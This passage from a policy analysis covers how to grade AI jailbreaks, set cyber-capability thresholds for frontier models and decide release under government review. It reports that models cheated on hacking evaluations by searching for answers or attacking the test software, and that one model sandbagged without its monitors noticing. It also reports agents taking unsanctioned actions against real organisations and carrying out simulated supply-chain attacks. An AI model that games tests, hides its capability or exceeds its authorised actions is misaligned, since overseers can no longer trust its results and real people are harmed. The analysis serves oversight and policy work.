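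But a developer can get a low level without arguing for one, by scoring capability gain as zero. It has more private information about that score than about any other, and it chooses which rival models to compare and how hard to test its own. If the zero is a mistake, the floor offers no protection, because it is zero too. Someone else could argue for raising the level, but would need evidence that perhaps only the developer has.

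Independent graders would be a better answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, tell all the affected developers and publish how long each developer took to fix them. Until then, they want developers that grade themselves to allow appeals to an outside expert. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. Such tests would have settled much of the June argument if the agencies had tried the technique on hard targets as well as easy ones.

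The industry has begun to write a common standard for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes version 1.0 of a scale from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The scale closely resembles Anthropic's draft, with four similar scores, each from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then. A scale shared by competitors is less open to one company's bias, but the Forum's founders all sell models that it would grade.

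### Adding up unlike things

Adding the scores can also give the same total to two jailbreaks that few officials would treat alike. Suppose each of four scores runs from 0 to 3. A jailbreak that gives an attacker only slight help, but is broad, effortless and public, gets 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. One that gives an attacker the full power of an unguarded model across many tasks, but takes more work to find and use, might get 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10.

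Adding the scores makes some sense if each one works like a logarithm, as Anthropic's description of the levels suggests. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, so the total would represent gain times breadth times ease times availability, which is a sensible rough formula for risk. But a score of 0 on a logarithmic scale only multiplies the other factors by one, so a jailbreak with zero gain could still get a high total from being easy and public. Anthropic needs its separate rule for zero gain to prevent this.

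The rule covers jailbreaks that give no help but not those that give very little. The Frontier Model Forum goes further and uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum also warns that a jailbreak with a score of zero isn't necessarily harmless, and says developers should handle such cases through their ordinary policies and security practices.

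Software security's standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber writes that CISA has stopped using those scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies, because they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. A jailbreak score could have the same defect, because a given technique is far more dangerous on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot.

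The four axes also don't measure how quickly the developer responds. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argued in June that what mattered was the severity of a breach and the speed of the countermeasures. Anthropic's draft lets graders raise the level if no repair is possible soon, but it gives the same score to a developer that repairs a jailbreak in a day and one that could but doesn't. Some officials complained in June about exactly this kind of inaction.

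### A baseline that keeps rising

The comparison with other tools creates a further difficulty, because those tools improve with every release. If a rival published a model at Mythos level that anyone could download, jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unlocked the same skills would fall to level 0 the next day, even though attackers would have become more dangerous.

FAR.AI's July results imply that an attacker refused by Fable 5 could instead jailbreak a less well-guarded rival for a few hundred dollars. If graders counted that rival's jailbroken abilities among the tools attackers already have, one company's poor safeguards would make bypasses of every other company's models look less serious. But graders would exaggerate what an attacker gains by jailbreaking Fable 5 if they left those abilities out. The phrase "comparable publicly deployed resources" in Anthropic's draft doesn't clearly settle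 whether a jailbroken rival counts.

The reply is that the score is meant to measure what one jailbreak adds, which is the right thing to measure when deciding about one model. Taking Fable 5 offline would have achieved little if criminals could immediately get the same help elsewhere. A falling score would be misleading only if officials took it to mean that the public had become safer. To avoid that mistake, they would have to publish the baseline and its date with each score, and keep a separate record of how much hacking ability was already widely available.

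## Whether a cyber capability line can be drawn and kept current

To keep a record of how much hacking ability is widely available, officials need a way to measure it. A capability threshold needs the same thing. In June the only threshold the public had heard of was "Mythos level", a phrase that could mean at least four things:

- scoring as well as a Mythos model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks;
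- completing a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish;
- finding and exploiting software flaws that no other available model can find;
- reaching a risk level that the developer defines and applies itself, such as OpenAI's Critical.

A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it completed a simulated network attack once in ten runs. It did much worse on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

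GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August, meets the benchmark definition. It built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Anthropic's own results (reported in Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). If "Mythos level" instead means finding flaws that no other available model can find, the release of GLM-5.3 may have pushed Mythos Preview below that level, although Mythos Preview itself hadn't changed.

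A developer's risk level would put the line in yet another place. GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview in the spring, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model at the Critical level. That rating depends on which targets count as well protected. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox, the compartment that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer, and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The security company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right, because the testers chose different systems and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". A government that used "hardened" in a threshold would have to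 name the systems it had in mind.

### Ten runs of one simulated attack

UK AISI's simulated attack, "The Last Ones", is the closest thing to a public test of Mythos level. It uses an imitation company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

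UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the first results in April 2026. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs and that GPT-5.5 had finished in 3 of 10, one more than Krikorian cited.

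Ten runs are very few. If a model's true chance of finishing is p and the runs are independent, the chance that it finishes exactly k of them is

P(k) = [10! ÷ (k! × (10 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

This formula gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For a model that finishes 3 of 10 runs, the 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. With a true rate of about 7%, a model would finish three or more runs only 2.5% of the time. With a true rate of about 65%, it would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

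| Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

All these intervals overlap. If GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos Preview were equally good and together finished nine of their 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more completed runs about 37% of the time. Even Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview are hard to tell apart by completed runs. The average number of steps uses more of the evidence, but it can rank models differently. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6, but it finished one run and Opus 4.6 finished none.

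More runs would fix much of this. Testers would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. A full run of Opus 4.6 cost UK AISI roughly $85 at advertised prices, so 42 would cost less than $4,000. Newer models may cost several times more, but that is cheap for a test that could decide whether a company may sell its best product. But extra runs wouldn't show how a model would do on a different network, and in May UK AISI had only two simulated networks.

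These results give weak support to the official's claim in June that no other company's model had passed the bar set by Mythos. GPT-5.5 finished exactly as often as the version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in April. The best evidence for the claim is UK AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished until the later version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs. The June order also covered Mythos 5, a newer model, and officials may have had classified results. But they didn't say which Mythos model set the bar, and the later version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many runs as the earlier one.

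### What moves a score

A model's test results depend heavily on how much work testers let it do, which they usually limit with a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. When testers raised the budget for narrower hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of the tasks that leading models could reliably complete rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14.

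UK AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A test with a small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks, which most resemble a real break-in. At the price UK AISI paid for Opus 4.6, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, and few serious attackers would stop there. Officials should include a token budget in any threshold and base it on what an attacker might spend.

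A model's score also depends on the tools it is given. UK AISI's narrower tests use only simple software for running commands and seeing the results, and the institute acknowledges that better software would raise the scores. On ExploitBench, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in about 14% of attempts, while CAISI reports that the most capable models completed about half of the tasks on average. Newer models or different set-ups could explain the gap. A rule that triggered review at a score of 25% would mean little unless officials also specified the set-up.

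CAISI and UK AISI switched off the American models' safeguards in their joint tests, as a capability test requires. Such testing can be dangerous. UK AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test and found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A government that requires tests with safeguards off also has to contain the models it tests.

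The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. They have no active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and their designers built in a path for the attacker. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Irregular avoids part of this problem with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The 95% intervals are roughly 32–45% and 11–20%, so this test separates the two models far more clearly than ten runs of a simulation could. Irregular's labels for the difficulty of the challenges predicted the results poorly, however:

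| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Human experts are evidently not very good at judging which challenges will be hard for a model. A threshold based on solving "hard problems" would therefore need results from several models to show which problems are hard for them.

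A model's training data may also include descriptions of old flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The replacement problems may have been harder, but a drop that large is a good reason to test models on unpublished flaws.

Models can also distort a test through their own behaviour. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, such as by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the software that ran the test. Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so UK AISI staff read the records of each run before publishing a score. A model that recognised a test and held back would look less capable than it is. OpenAI found that Astra could hold back without the company's monitors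 noticing when researchers pushed it to, but didn't report that Astra did so on its own initiative.

UK AISI had posted no result for Astra on its simulated networks by late November. In September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That is useful to know before releasing a model, but it mostly concerns what Astra tends to do rather than what it can do. A model that never attacked anything without an order could still be very useful to a criminal.

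### Was Mythos a break from the trend?

Some readers of UK AISI's April results thought the alarm about Mythos Preview was excessive. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that the model completed over 85% of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. But these tasks test one skill at a time, and Mythos Preview's lead appeared mainly in long attacks.

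If testers count only completed attacks, a steady improvement in reliability can look like a sudden lead of that kind. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row and has the same chance q of completing each one. Its chance of finishing is q³², which is about 1% when q is 87% and about 27% when q is 96%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, so the formula doesn't describe UK AISI's test exactly. But the difference between the models looks smaller when measured by average steps, 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, than by whether they ever finished.

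Mythos Preview found flaws in real software, including the 271 Firefox bugs and Glasswing's total of more than 10,000 flaws. This is the usual reply to the sceptics, and it avoids their doubts about artificial networks because no test designer planted those flaws. But Glasswing's total is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was unique, because it depends on how many people searched and how much computing power they used. Nobody has published how many flaws the same teams would have found with Opus 4.6.

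Anthropic's tests include a smaller comparison of that sort. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that Mythos Preview took control of the target program in 6 of 100 tasks drawn from real open-source projects, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded in none. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The test shows a real advance over Opus 4.6, though Mythos Preview still failed at most of the tasks.

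UK AISI's measurements support the same reading. It found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, both far exceeded the earlier trend. So the sceptics are probably wrong that nothing unusual happened in April 2026, but they have a good case that it didn't happen only at Anthropic.

Later models have also found flaws in real software. Astra found and exploited a flaw in a widely used database system. GLM-5.3, working with human researchers, found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them to read files from a visitor's computer. In November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI announced that its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. If "Mythos level" meant finding serious flaws in well-maintained software, several developers had reached it by the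 end of the year.

### How quickly a line ages

UK AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI uses a success rate of 80%, so a model with a 16-minute horizon succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon on hacking tasks doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If the horizon doubles every D months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

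2^(t/D)

If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it multiplies by about 2.8 in a year; if it doubles every 4.7 months, it multiplies by about 5.9. If officials set a threshold at four times the present horizon, they would have 16 months before models reached it at the slower rate, but just over 9 months at the faster one.

UK AISI doesn't know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 began an even faster trend. It also measured the 4.7-month doubling time with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, progress among models released over the past year looks about 60% faster, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so a test with a small one underestimates both how capable they are and how quickly they are improving.

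By May, UK AISI was running out of tests hard enough to measure leading models. It had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once testers removed the token limit. UK AISI needs longer tasks to estimate how long a task such models could handle. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as warning that models now master within months tests that were expected to last for years. A threshold tied to one of these tests may stay in force long after the test has stopped distinguishing between leading models.

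CAISI has a method that could keep a threshold consistent when the tests change. It combines results from several benchmarks on a single scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 4) would have about a 71% chance (odds of 10 to 4) after gaining 400 points. Officials could set the threshold as a score on this scale and replace tests that have become too easy with harder ones, provided they ran some of the same models on both.

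Such a scale is weak because it treats hacking as one ability. Kimi K3 built no complete exploit on ExploitBench but finished a whole simulated attack, and a single number doesn't show that difference. CAISI also had to estimate the model's position on the scale from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error. Officials could use separate scales for finding flaws, writing exploits and conducting long attacks, and begin review when a model passed the threshold on any of them.

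### Open models close behind

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open models with the closed models closest to them in ability. On narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which put it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it. UK AISI put the overall gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

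UK AISI cautioned that open models might not reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. GLM-5.3 came close to doing so on ExploitBench about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Schneier's June prediction that open models would soon follow has held up well on that benchmark. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free rival, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open model in a separate September assessment, quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

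If officials review the first model to reach a given capability level, they gain perhaps only half a year before anyone can download a similar model.

### A fixed line or a moving one

A fixed line is easy to state and plan for, but more and more models cross it. CAISI reported in the summer that four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", and Kimi K3 later did too. If completing it once triggered a review, officials would soon be reviewing every major release, including models less capable than ones people could download for free. Without many more testers, each review would become more superficial.

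A line set relative to available tools rises as those tools improve, so reviewers keep focusing on models that give attackers something new. Its effect depends heavily on the margin officials choose. If leading models' time horizons double every 4.7 months and open models follow 4 to 7 months behind, a leading model can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7)). A 1.5-times threshold would then cover every leading model, a four-times threshold would cover none, and a two-times threshold might cover a model one month and exempt a similar one the next. These numbers are only illustrative, because UK AISI measured the lag by comparing success rates rather than time horizons, but they show how small the usable range is.

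A moving line would also give foreign developers some control over American reviews. Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 raised the level of freely available tools, so under a relative rule an American company could then have released a somewhat stronger closed model without a review. Officials would have to measure each important open model as soon as it appeared, but CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, the month after the model's release.

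A relative line, like a jailbreak score based on available tools, can lead to fewer reviews as the danger grows. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. Disclosures also rise when defenders search harder, so they don't prove that attackers were using open models. But if attackers were, a relative line would have exempted new models of similar ability from review at just that time.

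A fixed line works better as the trigger than a comparison with available tools, because a developer can plan for it and a rival's release doesn't change it. Officials can then use the comparison to decide which models over the line need a long examination and which need only a quick check. They would have to revisit the fixed line every few months, since open models may reach it in four to seven months. If officials chose Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench as the classified level due by August 1, people could download a model that nearly matched it before the end of that month.

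## What should decide release once a model is over the line

A capability line determines which models officials examine, but not which of those models a developer may release. The June 2 order covers only the examination. As Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* points out, the order authorises no licensing requirement, so a model has no standard to meet by the end of the government's 30 days of access.

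The two sides in the June dispute agreed more about what should decide release than about what should trigger review. They disagreed about whether Fable 5's guardrails had held, but both saw the model's ability as the source of the danger and safeguards as the way to address it.

Their common ground suggests a two-stage rule. Officials review any model that reaches a stated capability, and the developer may release it to the public if its safeguards keep the remaining risk low enough. Officials then need a way to decide how low is enough.

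### A thousand would-be attackers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model at Mythos level to break into companies. The developer offers the model behind safeguards, and 1% of the attackers get past them. Monitoring stops 80% of those ten people before they do any damage, which leaves two:

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.80) = 2

Now suppose the developer publishes the model's weights instead. With no working safeguards and no monitoring, all 1,000 have the ability.

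Another developer sells a much weaker model with poor safeguards. All 1,000 attackers can jailbreak it, but it gives them nothing that free tools don't, so it adds no capable attackers. This model would still rank as the worst of the three by number of jailbreaks.

The 1% has to be the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards at some point in a whole campaign. Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, argues that any serious security claim must cover the whole campaign. If 1% were the chance per attempt, and each attacker made 200 independent attempts, about 866 of the 1,000 would get past the safeguards and about 173 would also escape the monitoring. Two hundred attempts would probably make an attacker easier to notice, so 173 may be too high. But officials learn very little from a reported 1% failure rate unless the developer says whether it applies to one attempt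 or a whole campaign.

Two successful attackers may be tolerable if each one causes a break-in that the victim can detect and repair. If a single success would be a catastrophe, officials should care about the chance that anyone succeeds. Each attacker in the example has a 0.2% chance, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Bringing this below 1% would require safeguards and monitoring that together let through only about one attacker in 100,000, compared with one in 500 now. Goertzel classes most hacking as recoverable, since victims can patch their systems and become harder to attack, and engineered pathogens as irreversible. That division is reasonable, though an attack that shuts down a hospital can also do irreversible harm. Officials would therefore need a stricter standard for biological misuse than for most hacking, and perhaps a separate one for attacks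 on critical infrastructure.

If a bypass is published, all 1,000 attackers may be able to copy it, and 200 would succeed if monitoring still stopped 80% of them. The total also depends on how quickly the developer fixes the bypass. With the same monitoring and 50 attackers trying it each day, 20 would succeed if the fix took two days and 100 if it took ten. A release standard should therefore include the developer's speed of repair as well as the strength of its safeguards at launch.

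In *Locked Down*, Leicht doubts that governments will accept answers of this kind. He writes that developers tend to offer probabilities and delays, and that neither meets an intelligence official's tolerance for risk or satisfies an alarmed politician. The events of June suggest that he is right about the politics, but zero tolerance for risk would rule out releasing any model over the line.

### Four rules for the same cases

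The table applies four rules to the invented cases. Under the first rule, officials stop any model with a known jailbreak. Under the capability rule, they stop any model over the line. Under the severity rule, they stop a model when somebody reports a sufficiently serious jailbreak. The last column shows the results of the two-stage rule.

| Invented case | Any jailbreak | Capability alone | Jailbreak severity | Capability, then safeguards |
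|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model behind safeguards, two attackers succeed | Stop | Stop | Release until someone reports a severe jailbreak | Examine, and release if two is acceptable |
| Same model, but one success would be catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Release until someone reports a severe jailbreak | Examine, and keep it from the public |
| Same model, with a published bypass | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop until the developer repairs it |
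| Strong model with open weights | Stop | Stop | Unclear, since users can simply remove the refusals | Examine, and refuse |
| Weak model that anyone can jailbreak | Stop | Release | Release | Release without a review |

The capability rule works well for the weak model, but it treats a release that arms two attackers the same as one that arms 1,000, so a developer would gain nothing under it by improving safeguards. The severity rule gives sensible results once a jailbreak is public, but it has no effect until somebody reports one.

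The two-stage rule separates all five cases but requires much more testing. Since a pass covers only the attacks known at the time, officials would also need grounds for reopening a case after release. A severity score like the ones that Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have drafted could provide them. A severe jailbreak of a model over the line would then trigger another test of its safeguards, while a minor one would only require the developer to fix it.

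### Six releases of 2026

We can compare the rules on real models if we set the line at roughly the hacking ability Mythos Preview showed in April 2026. Anthropic chose to restrict that model to vetted partners, and the US government was among the early users, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, which calls the model Mythos 5.

Government testers also had access to other unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May all five leading US developers had agreed to give CAISI early access, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. These agreements were voluntary and came before the June 2 order. They settled little, since Anthropic and the administration still disagree about whether officials had cleared Fable 5.

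Before the public release of GPT-5.6, the government asked OpenAI to start with vetted partners, a restriction that lasted two weeks. Altman said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). De Mooy notes that nobody published the criteria for choosing the partners, so a company left out couldn't tell what it lacked.

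OpenAI split its September release of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Business users in Daybreak, its programme for approved testers, got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to get a version with added cyber guardrails. Both versions withhold the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for government review, but officials have not published a result.

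Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and offered it first to members of its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these defenders could use it without the usual guardrails. *Gemini 4 Argon is Here But Not For You* (Droid Life, 2026) adds that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process for access before release. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Only paying subscribers could use it in Google's consumer app at first, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

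The open model in the comparison is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The US government is not known to have had any part in its release.

The table leaves out the any-jailbreak rule, under which officials would have stopped all six. Its other verdicts are estimates based on public evidence.

| Model | What happened | Capability alone | Jailbreak severity | Capability, then safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Vetted partners only | No public release | No public version to rate | Vetted partners only |
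| Fable 5 | Public, offline for 19 days, then public again | Stop | Leave it online if Amazon's finding was as minor as Anthropic says | Test before June 9, and release if the safeguards pass |
| GPT-5.6 | Vetted partners for two weeks, then public | Probably stop | Release, then investigate the universal jailbreak reported in August | Test, release if it passes, and test again in August |
| GPT-6 Astra | Approved testers, then paying users | Stop | Release until someone reports a severe jailbreak | Release the guarded version if it passes |
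| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders, then developers and paying users | Unknown | Release until someone reports a severe jailbreak | Test the public version if the model is over the line |
| GLM-5.3 | Public download | Probably stop | Unclear, since users can remove its refusals | Refuse, if officials had the power |

It is uncertain whether Fable 5 would have passed under the two-stage rule. Officials would have had to decide whether UK AISI's jailbreak, which extended to longer tasks, counted as a failure, but they would at least have done so before hundreds of millions of people had the model.

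GPT-5.6 shows the risk of relying on a single test. The Sol version would probably have passed a review based on FAR.AI's attacks, only days before the report of a universal jailbreak. A one-off approval would have left officials with no clear next step.

Argon is harder to place. Kovacs reports Google's claim that the model found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how Argon compares with Mythos Preview. Officials may know more from the voluntary process.

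The releases of Astra and Argon resembled the two-stage rule, with vetted users getting access first and the public getting a more restricted product. Outsiders can't tell whether the releases actually followed the rule, because the government hasn't published its framework and the only release standard on record for Astra is OpenAI's own. The company said its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. That is the right kind of standard, since it concerns the risk that remains after the safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient, and outsiders can't tell whether it would accept two successful attackers in 1,000 or 200.

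The two-stage rule gives its firmest answer for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model that the US government can do the least about. Goertzel argues that if attackers can get an ability elsewhere, closing one model doesn't stop them from using it and only reduces the number of defenders who have it. His argument is much stronger once a comparable open model exists than in the four to seven months before one arrives, when reviewing a closed model is most useful. Officials could therefore reasonably accept weaker safeguards for an older ability than for a new one.

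### Who does the second test, and by when

How well a two-stage rule works depends on the people who test the safeguards. CAISI would be the obvious choice to do the testing, but it is small and unsettled. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the body, now renamed CAISSI, had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

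The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default. The Institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

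If a developer instead has to wait until the agency finishes its review, officials can block a product indefinitely by never finishing. A compromise would let the developer offer the model to vetted users when the deadline passes, and give officials a short, fixed extension before public release.

### Access for vetted users

Vetted access means a developer lets people it has checked use a model's full abilities and gives everyone else a restricted version or nothing. Officials can then ask who should have the model instead of approving or blocking it for everyone.

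Google, for example, checks an applicant's security history and ethical record before granting access, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. An approved organisation may give access only to its own security, incident response or penetration testing teams. Each user must log in individually with a phishing-resistant method, and the organisation must track what users do. It may do work such as analysing malware or simulating an authorised attack, but only for defence or academic research, and it may not share or resell access.

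These checks make the account the weak point instead of the prompt, because an attacker who takes over an account doesn't need a jailbreak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme has 10,000 users and attackers take over one account in 5,000. Two attackers then get the full model, as many as in the earlier example of a guarded public release. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) accepts that intruders will steal credentials and that insiders may misuse a model. He still prefers logged access, because attackers already use stolen accounts and unrestricted models that nobody oversees. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of a company that sells AI planning software to the military, and he says it has a commercial interest in the access rules.

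Ondrejka's main example is the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack commands and exploit code the team needed to submit. The team turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model running on its own machines, and within hours reconstructed an attack of more than 17,000 recorded events. Ondrejka wants defenders to have emergency admission to vetted programmes during a major incident. He also suggests measuring how long an authorised defender has to wait for the best available tool. Officials could publish that figure without revealing anything useful to attackers.

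Smaller defenders face a longer wait. Google tells applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team, and it assumes in its conditions that an organisation has security staff. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software may have neither. Google plans to admit hundreds more partners, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. OpenAI has announced more subsidised access to Daybreak for utilities, local governments and financial institutions, but subsidies don't solve a shortage of people to run the tool.

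A developer could also check the task instead of the organisation. Goertzel suggests that a model asked to repair code could supply the repair and a test but withhold the steps of a working attack, releasing more only if the user proves they control the code. This would suit a small company repairing its own website, but it would work less well for open-source software, because many people entitled to look for its flaws don't control the project.

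Foreign allies have a different complaint. The June 12 letter restricted access by nationality, so it treated a British hospital the same as a hostile intelligence service. When officials first let Mythos 5 return, the organisations they approved were American. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the directive may be only the start of treating AI development as a security matter, and Mondaq warns foreign businesses that they could lose tools they depend on. In October, Conner still listed as unknown whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with other governments.

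An ally that can't rely on access to an American model has good reason to use an open one, which may well be Chinese. The US government would then have less influence over how the ally uses AI, and American developers would have no logs to search for misuse. Officials could avoid some of this by vetting foreign hospitals, banks and government agencies on the same terms as American ones, and by stating in advance when they would withdraw access.

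### Whether review should start before internal use

The laboratory incidents that developers disclosed between July and September 2026 arose during testing and training, and none required a member of the public to jailbreak a released model. In the July case, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do, so a test of the safeguards would have been irrelevant.

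Dillingham's *Control Failure* concludes that a review tied to public release comes too late, because the most capable and least restricted versions of a model exist inside the laboratory first. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that developers increasingly use such models to help build their successors, so a security failure in one could spread to the next. Under the June 2 order, the 30-day period ends when a model is released to partners. A model that its developer uses only internally has no such release date, so officials might never see it.

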